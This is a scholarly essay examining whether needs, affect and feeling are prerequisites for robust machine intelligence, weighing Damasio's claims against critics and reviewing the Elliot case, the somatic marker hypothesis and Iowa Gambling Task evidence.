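# Homeostasis, affect and feeling as claimed prerequisites for robust intelligence

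## Homeostasis, affect, feeling and three forms of the claim

Several affective neuroscientists, who study how brains produce emotion and feeling, hold that intelligence grew out of keeping a body alive. The best known of them is Antonio Damasio of the University of Southern California. Some of these researchers conclude that no machine will be intelligent in the flexible way that animals and people are until it has needs of its own, something like feelings, and something to lose. If they are right, more computing power and data will not be enough, and engineers will have to build machines that look after themselves. Otherwise, a system that needs nothing may one day match people at everything, and we cannot infer its limits from its lack of hunger or fear.

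In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the observation that researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals they are. A chess program pursues a goal that its programmer chose. An organism has to stay alive whatever else it does, and Man and Damasio propose that an intelligent machine should also aim to preserve itself. Assessing this proposal requires several terms from physiology and psychology that people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech.

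### Regulating and sensing the body

*Homeostasis* is the process of keeping internal variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range a system needs to keep working. The physiologist Claude Bernard argued that life depends on stable conditions inside the body, and Walter Cannon later named their regulation. *Bridging physiology and psychology* (Kamel-ElSayed, Waly and Mohiyeddini, 2026) describes the textbook picture, in which each variable has a target value, its *set point*, and a departure from it triggers a correction. For example, people sweat when they are too hot and shiver when they are too cold. *Drive* measures how far the variables are from their set points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) uses drive to explain why the same meal can be good for a hungry animal, whose drive it reduces, and bad for an overfed one,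 whose drive it increases.

*Allostasis* is regulation that predicts needs before they arise, whereas homeostasis corrects errors after they occur. *Stratodynamics*, a work on biological regulation, notes that cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the body can begin to release insulin at the sight or smell of food, before sugar from the meal reaches the blood. Kamel-ElSayed and colleagues would widen the word "homeostasis" to include such anticipation. Two separate words are better for discussing machines, because a machine can easily correct errors without forecasting anything.

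*Interoception* is the sensing of the state of one's own body. Much of it never reaches awareness. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* counts a racing heart among the signals that people can notice and blood pH among those that they cannot. Sensing a bodily state is also distinct from regulating it, since a person may notice a fever but be unable to lower it.

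### Affect, emotion and feeling

*Affect* is the aspect of a state that ranges from good to bad and from less to more aroused. Psychologists call the good-or-bad dimension valence. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, but elation is more aroused. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, valence and arousal are perhaps the dimensions on which theories of emotion agree most.

Affect in this sense need not be conscious. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment that suggests what unfelt affect might be. Researchers flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, so they could not report whatever had shifted in them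 towards good or bad.

An *emotion* is a coordinated pattern of bodily and behavioural responses. In fear, the heart speeds up, the muscles tense, and the animal freezes or runs. A *feeling* is the conscious experience of a bodily or emotional state. The emotion of fear can therefore occur without the feeling of fear, and some feelings belong to no emotion. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, classify hunger, thirst and wellbeing as "homeostatic feelings" and warn against confusing them with emotions.

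Not everyone uses these terms this way. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, adopt Damasio's distinction between emotions, which are reactions that regulate the body, and feelings, which are mental representations of the resulting changes. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux now holds that the feeling is the essence of the emotion, which rules out the unfelt emotions that Damasio considers routine. The meaning of "affect" is also unsettled. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* treats affect as inherently felt. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* cites a survey that considered 92 definitions of emotion.

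Berridge observes that he, Damasio and LeDoux all distinguish the reaction from the experience, so they disagree partly about which of the two to call "emotion". This choice affects what it means to say that robots need emotions. In Damasio's vocabulary, it means that engineers should organise a robot's responses in a certain way, while in LeDoux's it means that robots must be conscious. From here on, "emotion" means the response, whether or not it is felt, "feeling" means only the conscious experience, and "affect" is used without implying that anything is or isn't felt.

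### Stakes

A system has *stakes* when its actions can damage or preserve its own ability to keep working. A gazelle, for example, may die if it misjudges a single lion. Having a goal is not enough to give a system stakes. A chess program tries to win, but it can lose a thousand games and still play the next one as well as the first.

*Vulnerability* is the circular case of stakes, in which a worse internal state makes a system worse at repairing that state. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) illustrate this with a learner that has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and sometimes drink from them to manage its own alertness. If it mistakes beer for coffee, it grows drowsier, which makes it more likely to get the next cup wrong. In their view, information becomes meaningful to a system when it bears on the system's upkeep.

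### Four cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm again. It has a set point and corrects errors, which is why *The Constrained Disorder Principle* calls the older, purely reactive models of homeostasis "thermostat-like". But a thermostat regulates the room's temperature rather than its own condition, and it would work just as well in a cold house. It therefore has the feedback loop without homeostasis in the strict sense, and nothing is at stake for it.

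A bacterium has no nervous system, but it has homeostasis and stakes, because it regulates its own chemistry and dies if the regulation fails. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, Damasio describes bacteria as "self-regulated without having a self", able to sense but not to feel. It is less clear whether they have affect. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison behaves as if one were good and the other bad. Kret and colleagues class this kind of approach and avoidance as "emotion primitives", which simple organisms share with people. Whether these count as affect depends on how simple a control state the term can cover.

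Hunger in a person illustrates all of these terms. Her energy stores run down and her body acts to restore them (homeostasis). Signals from her gut and blood reach her brain (interoception), her state becomes unpleasant and restless (affect), and she is aware of it as hunger (feeling). She need not have an emotion, though an empty refrigerator may provoke one. When she smells bread, her body may release insulin before she takes a bite (allostasis). If she goes without food too long, she becomes weak, muddled and worse at finding food, so she is vulnerable as well as needy.

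The last example is a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when the battery falls to 15 per cent. It measures an internal variable that it depends on and acts to restore it, so it has homeostasis, along with a simple counterpart of interoception. If it recharges early because the next room is large, it has allostasis too. It has little at stake, because if the battery goes flat, its owner can carry it to the charger and it will resume working. Damasio made much the same point to Nautilus, saying that a robot has switches that always work the same way, whereas a living body grows, declines and dies. The robot also isn't vulnerable, as long as it steers as well on a low battery as on a full one. A designer could change that by letting a low charge slow the processor down, which would impair the robot's ability to work out how to recharge, but neither design requires the robot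 to feel anything.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

Disputes about whether AI needs homeostasis, affect or feeling mostly concern two kinds of technology. A *language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues text. It consists of an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training algorithm uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust these connections so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. With further training, the model learns to follow instructions, answer questions and operate other software. Damasio objects to calling such systems minds like ours. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes passages from his new book in which he writes that language models have no body and so cannot have feelings such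 as hunger, and that artificial minds "have nothing to lose".

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error. An agent, here a program that chooses actions, receives a number called the reward after it acts, and it gradually learns to behave in ways that bring in more reward over time. Many such agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates how well things will go from the present situation. A chess player makes a similar estimate when she likes the look of a position twenty moves before the end. Yoshida and colleagues point out that in the standard form of the method, the designer decides beforehand what earns reward. Reward is therefore not the same as need, since an agent that earns none can keep running undamaged. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models, so one system often combines the two technologies.

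### Skill on a test and robust intelligence

Both technologies have produced machines that do well on particular tasks. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a report on the 2019 proposal, contrasts machines that diagnose diseases or play Go with a more general intelligence that can handle unfamiliar situations. *Robust intelligence* is the ability to keep performing well when conditions change in ways the system was not prepared for. A high score on a fixed test is weak evidence of it, because the test may resemble the material the system learned from, and two systems with the same score can perform differently once the rules change.

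In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes while the inputs themselves stay the same. Man and colleagues define this using *x* for what the system observes and *y* for the right label. P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the observation, differs between training and testing, while P(*x*) does not. Their example is a website that shows advertisements. At the start of a pandemic, customers who used to respond to travel offers suddenly respond to home furnishings, though they look the same to the system. A robust system would also have to cope with new inputs, which often occur outside the laboratory. Robustness comes in degrees, and no human or machine is robust against everything.

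### Origin, advantage and necessity

The thesis about needs and intelligence comes in three forms. The *origin claim* is that intelligence evolved out of life regulation. Man and colleagues make this claim when they call high-level cognition an outgrowth of resources that first served homeostasis. The claim is about natural history, not machines.

The *advantage claim* is that giving a machine needs or stakes makes it more adaptable. Man and colleagues make this claim too, though they say the benefit appears "under certain conditions". An engineer can test it by building two machines that differ only in whether they have needs and then changing their surroundings.

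The *necessity claim* is that no machine can be robustly and generally intelligent without needs, stakes or feelings. Science News comes close to this claim when it reports that Man and Damasio see feelings as "the missing ingredient" of general intelligence, though the phrase is the reporter's. In their own summary, Man and Damasio say more cautiously that an intelligent agent should aim at self-preservation and that machines designed on homeostatic principles would work better across a range of environments. The necessity claim is weaker if it requires only needs, which the robot vacuum cleaner already has in a small way, than if it requires feelings, which involve consciousness.

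The origin claim can be true even if the advantage claim is false. Writing grew out of bookkeeping in ancient Mesopotamia, but keeping accounts doesn't make someone a better novelist. Similarly, brains may have evolved to regulate bodies even if a machine would gain nothing from having a body to regulate. The advantage claim can also be true even if the necessity claim is false. A robot that guards its own battery and joints might adapt faster than an otherwise identical robot, but engineers might achieve the same adaptability another way, such as through more varied training. Support for one claim therefore doesn't carry over to the next. A single robustly and generally intelligent machine without needs, stakes or feelings would refute the necessity claim but not the other two.

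Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether it could be robustly intelligent. A machine might conceivably be robustly intelligent without feeling anything, or feel something without being more capable as a result. Damasio often discusses the two questions together. For example, he told Nautilus that a vulnerable robot could develop consciousness, though not a consciousness like ours.

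## The argument that intelligence grows out of life regulation

Damasio has developed the origin claim over three books. In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) he looks for the roots of human culture in the biology of single cells. In *Feeling and Knowing* (2021) he describes how living things without minds gave rise to creatures with them, and in *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness* (2026) he argues that consciousness starts with feelings such as hunger and thirst. The argument common to the books has four premises:

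1. Every living thing has to regulate its internal state, or it dies.
2. Nervous systems evolved because they helped bodies do this.
3. Feelings inform an animal how well the regulation is going.
4. Reasoning developed on top of feeling and still depends on it.

If all four claims are true, human intelligence grows out of life regulation. Few biologists would dispute that living things regulate themselves or that nervous systems help them do it. They disagree about what feelings are and what it means for reasoning to depend on them.

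### From cells to reasoning

Life began about four billion years ago and did without nervous systems until about 500 million years ago. Damasio told Gardels, in *The Biological Origins Of Culture*, that nervous systems are "useful servants" of older systems such as metabolism, hormones, immunity and circulation. He thinks they have gained considerable independence from these systems but are "by no means free" of them.

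Damasio's account of pain shows how he thinks feeling arose. When something cuts the skin, nearby blood vessels widen, white blood cells gather to fight infection, the tissue releases an opioid that dulls the pain, and the muscles flinch. Simple organisms recoiled from damage long before nervous systems existed, as he points out in the 2018 book. An animal whose nervous system can map all these changes also experiences pain, which forces its attention onto the injury.

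In Nautilus' *I Feel, Therefore I Am*, an extract from his 2021 book, Damasio compares a feeling to an examination grade for success at living. He explained on The Jim Rutt Show that good feelings are useful too, because an animal that feels well is free to do things other than stay alive, such as mate. He also thinks that a feeling belongs to body and brain together and is more than the brain's picture of the body. He bases this on the nerves that carry signals from the body's interior. Many of their fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation around most of the fibres for sight and hearing, and in some places no barrier separates the nerve cells from the blood, so chemicals in the body can act on these nerves directly.

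Reasoning comes last in this account. Damasio told Gardels that reason and science produced many of the tools of human progress, but largely in response to homeostatic needs, and he endorsed David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. In *I feel, therefore I am*, a review of Damasio's latest book, Eagleman (2026) explains that Damasio's "feeling mind" continuously marks everything else in the mind as positive, neutral or negative. The main evidence that people still depend on this marking comes from patients with brain damage who do well on intelligence tests but make ruinous decisions.

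"Depends" here may mean only that feelings give people a reason to think, as when a thirsty hiker works out where the nearest stream is. It may also mean that feelings do part of the thinking, for example by directing attention or ruling out bad options before the person considers them. A machine can get a reason to think from its user's instructions, so a machine without feelings risks reasoning badly only if feelings do part of the thinking.

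Damasio's remarks about machines fit the weaker meaning fairly well. He told Gardels that the mind has two registers. The first covers perception, movement, memory, reasoning and language, and he said that AI captures it well. The second covers emotions and feelings, and he said, "Current AI and robotics do not address this second register." But if computation captures reasoning well, then reasoning in a machine doesn't depend on feeling, even if it does in people. According to USC's *The messy biological basis of culture*, a review of the 2018 book, Damasio rejects the belief that algorithms independent of any particular material could fully capture human nature, but a machine could be very intelligent without doing so.

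The latest book doesn't close this gap. Eagleman reports that Damasio accepts that language models are formidable and that the brain is slow compared with them. Diário de Notícias' *Os heróis silenciosos que deram “coragem” a António Damásio* quotes the book's stated main aim, which is to explain how consciousness is made. One sentence in the book would make feeling necessary for intelligence. Cooperman quotes Damasio describing intelligence as "the efficiency with which we pair feelings with thoughts and memory". If this defines all intelligence, feeling is necessary by definition, and no experiment on a machine could test the claim. But the definition would also exclude bacteria, which Damasio considers intelligent and incapable of feeling. It makes more sense as a description of human intelligence, which would leave open what machines need.

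### Panksepp, Barrett and Solms

Three other researchers have reached similar views by different routes. Jaak Panksepp, an Estonian-American neuroscientist who died in 2017, studied emotion in animals when many of his colleagues thought such work unscientific. He identified seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In *The brain is not a computer*, Olkowski describes the three levels of Panksepp's theory. Raw emotional feelings come from old regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Thoughts about experience depend largely on the upper part of the limbic system, which lies between those regions and the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the cortex. Only thoughts about thoughts require the neocortex. Panksepp and his colleagues supported the theory with experiments in which young rats whose cortex had been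 removed soon after birth still played with one another.

This evidence, including rats that play without a cortex, is good support for one part of the origin claim, that emotional systems are older than reasoning and can run without it. It doesn't show that reasoning depends on emotional systems, which is the necessity claim. Panksepp's theory is about mammals, and he died before language models came into wide use. Olkowski, a philosopher, applies his theory to AI to argue against the idea that engineers could reproduce consciousness in silicon.

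In *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020), Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues that the brain's most important job is to budget the body's resources, such as water, salt and glucose, by predicting what the body will need. She calls this allostasis. Standing up, for instance, requires a rise in blood pressure, and a person feels faint if the rise comes too late. In her view, thinking evolved because it helped to balance this budget, and affect is a rough summary of the budget's current state.

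Unlike Panksepp, Barrett holds that the brain constructs emotions such as fear and anger from affect, past experience and learned concepts, rather than having an inborn circuit for each. Both theories trace the mind back to the care of the body, so the origin claim doesn't depend on choosing between them. Barrett's account supports the origin claim but gives no direct support to the other two claims. A brain that evolved to budget glucose may have become good at prediction in general, but engineers can train a machine to predict without giving it anything to budget. Her best-known work on AI, a 2019 review with four colleagues, criticises software meant to read people's emotions from their faces and doesn't address what a machine would need to be intelligent.

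Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, gives the most specific account of what feeling is for. Mammals usually breathe without thinking, an inborn response that keeps their blood gases in balance. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) imagine animals trapped in a burning building, with too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide for ordinary breathing to work. Without feelings, the animals' behaviour becomes more random. A few happen to do the right thing and survive, while the rest die. If the survivors' genes inclined them to act that way, their descendants may inherit a new instinct. An animal that feels itself suffocating has a better chance of surviving, because the feeling worsens or eases as it moves and it can change course in time.

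Solms and colleagues add that an animal has to keep its needs distinct. Suppose it rated overheating and suffocation at 8 out of 10 each and added them up to a total need of 16 out of 20. It could then lower the total by backing away from a fire, but still suffocate. Each need has to stay within its own limits, so the animal must choose which to deal with now. The choice depends on opportunity as well as urgency. For example, a person may not notice a full bladder until a long lecture ends and she can do something about it.

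This account bears more directly on robust intelligence than the other three, because it concerns situations for which no instinct has prepared the animal. It supports the advantage claim as well as the origin claim, since an agent that can tell whether its condition is improving should cope better with unfamiliar danger than one that cannot. Feeling helps an animal find new ways to meet an old need, but it does not help against a threat the body cannot sense. People feel air hunger mainly because carbon dioxide builds up in their blood. Fires also produce carbon monoxide, which causes no such feeling and kills people who never notice it.

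The example also doesn't show that the signal has to be conscious, because affect that the animal didn't feel would steer it towards the exit just as well. Solms and colleagues reply that a signal with the right properties is a feeling, but that is a thesis about consciousness. They contrast current AI with their own simulated agent, which has needs to meet. They write that "LLMs lack existential stakes" because a wrong answer doesn't affect a language model's survival. This doesn't settle how well such models can solve problems.

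### Bacteria, and LeDoux on survival circuits

Bacteria are a problem for the argument that intelligence grows out of life regulation, because they regulate themselves superbly but can't do arithmetic or plan a route. In *How Do We Make Sense of the Meaning of Consciousness?*, an excerpt from the 2021 book, Damasio nonetheless calls bacteria intelligent, "remarkably so", though they have no minds. In his account, bacteria have a "non-explicit" competence, which consists of chemical processes, while people also have an explicit kind that works with images and reasons.

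This reply makes the origin claim easier to defend but less informative. If successful self-regulation counts as intelligence, intelligence grew out of regulation almost by definition. But if intelligence means flexible problem-solving, bacteria have regulated themselves for billions of years without developing much of it. Something else must have been needed, perhaps nervous systems or the demands of moving about among other animals. This doesn't refute Damasio, who never said that regulation was enough by itself, but it does mean that engineers shouldn't expect homeostasis alone to make a robot intelligent.

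LeDoux disputes the premise about feeling. He became known at New York University for tracing the pathways through which a rat's brain detects a threat and makes the animal freeze. Since 2012 he has called such pathways "survival circuits", and he denies that they produce the feeling of fear. He thinks the feeling arises when cortical systems use memory and a sense of self to interpret what is happening. When a threatening picture appears too briefly for people to notice it, their palms may sweat and the amygdala, a region central to threat responses, may become active, yet they report no fear. Drugs that make rats less timid often do little for anxious patients. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine argued in 2016 that this may be because the drugs act on survival circuits rather than on the feeling patients want relief from.

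Damasio and LeDoux both trace survival behaviour back to single cells, LeDoux in *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), and both think that creatures without nervous systems had defensive reactions but no feelings. They disagree about when feeling evolved. Damasio thinks that even simple nervous systems probably allow some feeling, while LeDoux ties it to much later and more elaborate brains. Animals and people with little or no cortex seem to support Damasio, Panksepp and Solms, since they can still show what looks like pleasure or distress. LeDoux can answer that this behaviour comes from the survival circuits and proves nothing about experience, so behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the matter.

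If LeDoux is right, feelings are a product of advanced cognition, so advanced cognition can't have evolved from them. That would remove the evolutionary support for arguing that machines need feelings. One could still argue that they need regulation, because reasoning might depend on survival circuits.

Damasio has said different things about how much depends on feeling. In Scientific American's *Feeling Our Emotions* he said that emotions without conscious feelings would not be enough for an organism to survive in a changing environment. In *The Strange Order of Things* he concedes that nature could have evolved differently and "not stumbled upon feelings". Perhaps he means that creatures like us now need feelings, although other creatures might have evolved an alternative. That position is reasonable, but it is incompatible with the claim that feeling is necessary for every possible intelligence.

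### From origin to necessity

In *Human Intelligence Can’t Be Transferred To Machines*, a commentary on his interview with Damasio, Gardels writes that if human intelligence is grounded in biology, "by definition it can’t be transferred to machines". This doesn't follow, because human intelligence could have originated in biology even if intelligence doesn't require it. In the interview itself, Damasio answered a charge of biological reductionism by saying that origins and mechanisms "must be distinguished from outcomes", and the same distinction applies to machines.

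Ma and Narayanan, two researchers at Damasio's own university, make the objection in detail in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). They argue that nobody can infer that intelligence requires a living body merely because every intelligent agent so far has had one. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a rich and changing world, hard enough to demand intelligence, and argue that another sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could demand it too. Their example of a task that happens to be difficult enough is Damasio's "homeostatic imperative". They broadly agree with the computer scientists who think that maximising a suitable reward is all intelligence requires.

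Their wider argument rests on four properties drawn from five published definitions of intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a program without a body could have all four, but its symbols would need *grounding*, a connection to something outside themselves that lets the program tell better states from worse ones. Their example is an imaginary language model that has to earn money online. It might fix other people's code for pay, compare the income from each kind of work, and ask a human helper to handle bank transfers. They say that affect and consciousness are part of human intelligence but not of intelligence as such.

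The point about survival is sound, and it is enough to show that we can't infer that intelligence needs life regulation from the fact that it grew out of it. Ma and Narayanan's positive case that intelligence can do without affect is weaker. They leave affect out of their definition of intelligence, so they can't then claim to have discovered that intelligence doesn't need it. Their money-making agent is hypothetical, and they stipulate that energy and computing power cost it practically nothing, which removes the upkeep that Damasio thinks matters. They also argue mainly against the need for a body, which is different from the need to have something at stake. A program with no body could have something at stake if it had to pay for its own computing time and shut down when the money ran out.

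Damasio's best reply is that a function built on regulation may not be separable from it. Regulation may have been needed only while intelligence arose, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only while it is being built. But if nervous systems are "by no means free" of the older systems, intelligence may still depend on regulation, as an arch depends on its footings. The bare nerve fibres fit this second possibility, since they let the body's chemistry act directly on the signals that the brain receives.

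But a function can be inseparable from its origins in one kind of creature without being so in every possible system. Feathers probably evolved first for warmth or display, and birds now need them to fly, but aeroplanes fly without them. Similarly, losing feelings might wreck a person's judgement even though a machine could exercise good judgement by other means. To establish the necessity claim, Damasio would have to show that no other means could work, which can't be shown from anatomy.

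A good test of whether human intelligence can be separated from feeling would be to see whether people who had lost the relevant feelings could still manage a job, money and friendships through years of changing circumstances. Success on a written test would not be enough, because feelings are claimed to matter most when the problem is open-ended and personal. If such people consistently failed because they lacked those feelings, and not because the same injury had damaged their memory or planning, that would support the claim that the two are inseparable.

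A robustly and generally intelligent machine without needs, stakes or feelings would be decisive evidence against the argument. Researchers would have to check that it had no hidden equivalent of a need, such as an internal variable that it had to keep within bounds to keep working. The argument would gain support if machines kept failing in a particular way however much engineers improved their training, but stopped failing that way when engineers gave them something to regulate.

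Damasio's defenders could object that a language model would be an unfair test, because it learns from text written by people with feelings and may reproduce judgements that those feelings helped to form. If so, machine intelligence would also stem indirectly from life regulation. The necessity claim would still be false, because it concerns what the machine itself must have.

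## Evidence from people whose emotions are impaired

The most important patient behind Damasio's view of reasoning is a man he and Paul Eslinger described in 1985 under the initials EVR. Damasio called him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible at home and at work until surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The operation left damage on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets.

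### Elliot

In Damasio's account, Elliot recovered physically but could no longer run his life. If he had documents to sort at work, he might spend the whole afternoon reading one of them, or wondering whether to file them by date or by size. He lost his job and then others. He put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His first and second marriages ended. Because he seemed healthy and clever, people thought he was malingering.

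The patient's measured intelligence was superior. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that his short-term and working memory were normal and that he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. He also solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people when researchers described them to him. After listing many sensible ways to handle one such situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

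Damasio noticed that Elliot described his own ruin without distress. Elliot said that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer did. Since his knowledge, memory, attention and language all seemed intact, Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion might explain his bad decisions. This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the tests detecting any other impairment that could explain the decisions. People taking a test are told what the problem is and when they have finished, but Elliot's trouble began when he had to decide these things himself. He might have lost some ability to organise his own affairs that the tests didn't measure.

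### How a bodily signal could guide a choice

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes a mechanism that works roughly as follows when, for example, a woman's cousin asks her for a loan:

1. She has lent him money before, lost it, and felt sick about it. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between this kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it.
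2. When he asks again, she recalls the facts and imagines what might happen if she agreed. At almost the same moment, the stored link activates regions that produce emotional responses, such as the amygdala.
3. Her body changes, perhaps with a tightening stomach, and her brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the "body loop". Alternatively, the brain regions that map the body adopt the same pattern while the body itself stays as it was, which he calls the "as if body loop" and thinks people may use more often.
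4. The pattern occurs together with the thought of lending the money and marks that option as bad. She may notice a sinking feeling, or the marker may bias her choice without her noticing anything.
5. She drops the bad option early and reasons about the ones that remain.

Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good. The person must either compare them by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error, or pick one on impulse. This would explain both Elliot's afternoons of filing and his bankruptcy.

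If the hypothesis is right, bodily regulation is part of reasoning itself, which is the stronger of the two ways reasoning might depend on feeling. Damasio suspects that a mechanism that evolved for telling good from bad in matters of survival now also guides decisions about friendships, money and even abstract problems. The marker doesn't have to be conscious, so in this report's terms, the hypothesis implies that good decisions need affect but leaves open whether they need feeling.

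Damasio's group first tested the idea by measuring *skin conductance*, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. They showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the disturbing pictures, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. These patients still responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their bodies could react, but the meaning of a picture no longer triggered a reaction.

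### The Iowa Gambling Task

Since ordinary tests had missed Elliot's problem, Damasio's group, then at the University of Iowa, invented a card game to detect it. The player receives $2,000 in play money and sees four decks that look alike. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player may switch decks at any time, and the game stops without warning after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original decks card by card, and the first ten cards of each work out like this:

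| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but players lose an average of $25 per card on A and B and gain $25 on C and D. Players can't easily work this out as they go. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track aloud, and none could give the net result of each deck.

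The 1994 experiment compared 44 healthy people with Elliot, six other patients with ventromedial damage, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy people tried every deck, were drawn at first to A and B, and then moved to C and D. The nine patients with damage elsewhere played as well as the healthy people, though several had memory problems. Elliot and the other ventromedial patients kept going back to A and B. When one of those decks cost them a large sum, they avoided it for a while, as healthy people did, but they soon returned. Elliot did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and again six months later, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

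Bechara and colleagues chose the six patients because they already made poor decisions in daily life. The result therefore shows that the game detects this problem, but not how often such damage causes it.

To test whether the patients simply craved the $100 rewards, the researchers built a version of the game in which the penalties came up front and the rewards came later. The patients did badly at that too. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future and were guided by immediate prospects, whether good or bad.

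Next, the group recorded sweating in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people during the game (*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, 1996). As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, though they sweated normally when they lost money.

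In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues tested whether the sweating came before the knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played while the researchers measured their skin conductance. After 20 cards, and every ten cards from then on, the researchers stopped the game to ask what the players knew and felt about it. By about card 50, all the healthy players had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. According to India Environment Portal's *The best guide*, seven of the ten could explain by card 80 which decks to avoid, and the other three chose well anyway. The researchers reported that even before they had a hunch, healthy players had begun to sweat ahead of risky choices and to prefer the good decks.

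Three of the patients also worked out which decks were bad, but they kept choosing them and still showed no anticipatory sweating. This result matters more to the claim that reasoning depends on affect than the timing of the healthy players' sweating does, because these patients seem to have had the relevant knowledge and failed to act on it, much as Elliot did in everyday life. The timing supports only the narrower claim that markers can work before people have conscious knowledge.

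### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the narrower claim in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They suspected that players knew more than the 1997 questions had revealed, because someone asked to "tell me all you know" may not mention a tentative idea. They had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 play it with a detailed questionnaire. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, estimate its average result, say how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were, and name the deck they would choose if they could draw from only one.

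With the original questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. With the detailed questions, most players could already identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far when they were first asked, at card 20. Nearly all those who were choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by card 50 at least 80 per cent of players knew, on every measure used, that C and D were the good decks. They also noted that the 1997 data contained no statistically significant difference in sweating before that point. The sweating could therefore have resulted from conscious knowledge.

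Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, and they accepted that unconscious biases might still play some part. Later researchers who combined detailed questions with skin recordings found that most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. They found no anticipatory response that distinguished good decks from bad ones before players had this knowledge, which is evidence against the idea that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge.

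Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the central point of their theory had always been that emotional signals assist reasoning, whether or not the person knows the facts. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat. Their first point makes the theory compatible with the finding about what healthy players knew, but Maia and McClelland already had an answer to the question about the patients. If the damage cuts both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands, patients will choose badly and fail to sweat, without either failure causing the other.

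### The order of the cards

Another objection is that the order of the cards makes a losing deck look good at first. Deck B pays $100 a card and charges nothing until about the ninth card, so a player who draws eight cards from it is $800 ahead, compared with $400 for eight cards from deck D. To do well, players have to reverse their early good opinion of deck B, and the patients might have trouble doing that.

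Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this by reordering the cards within each deck, with the same payoffs, so that decks A and B no longer looked better at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then performed about as well as healthy people overall. If they had lost the markers that distinguish good options from bad ones, they should have struggled with the reordered decks as well.

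Fellows and Farah had earlier found the same weakness in a much simpler task, in which one of two choices wins until the experimenter switches them. Patients with ventromedial damage learned the first arrangement normally but had trouble after the switch. In a similar experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes could say that the rules had changed but kept responding in the old way. In both studies, patients who had more trouble with the switch also had more trouble in daily life.

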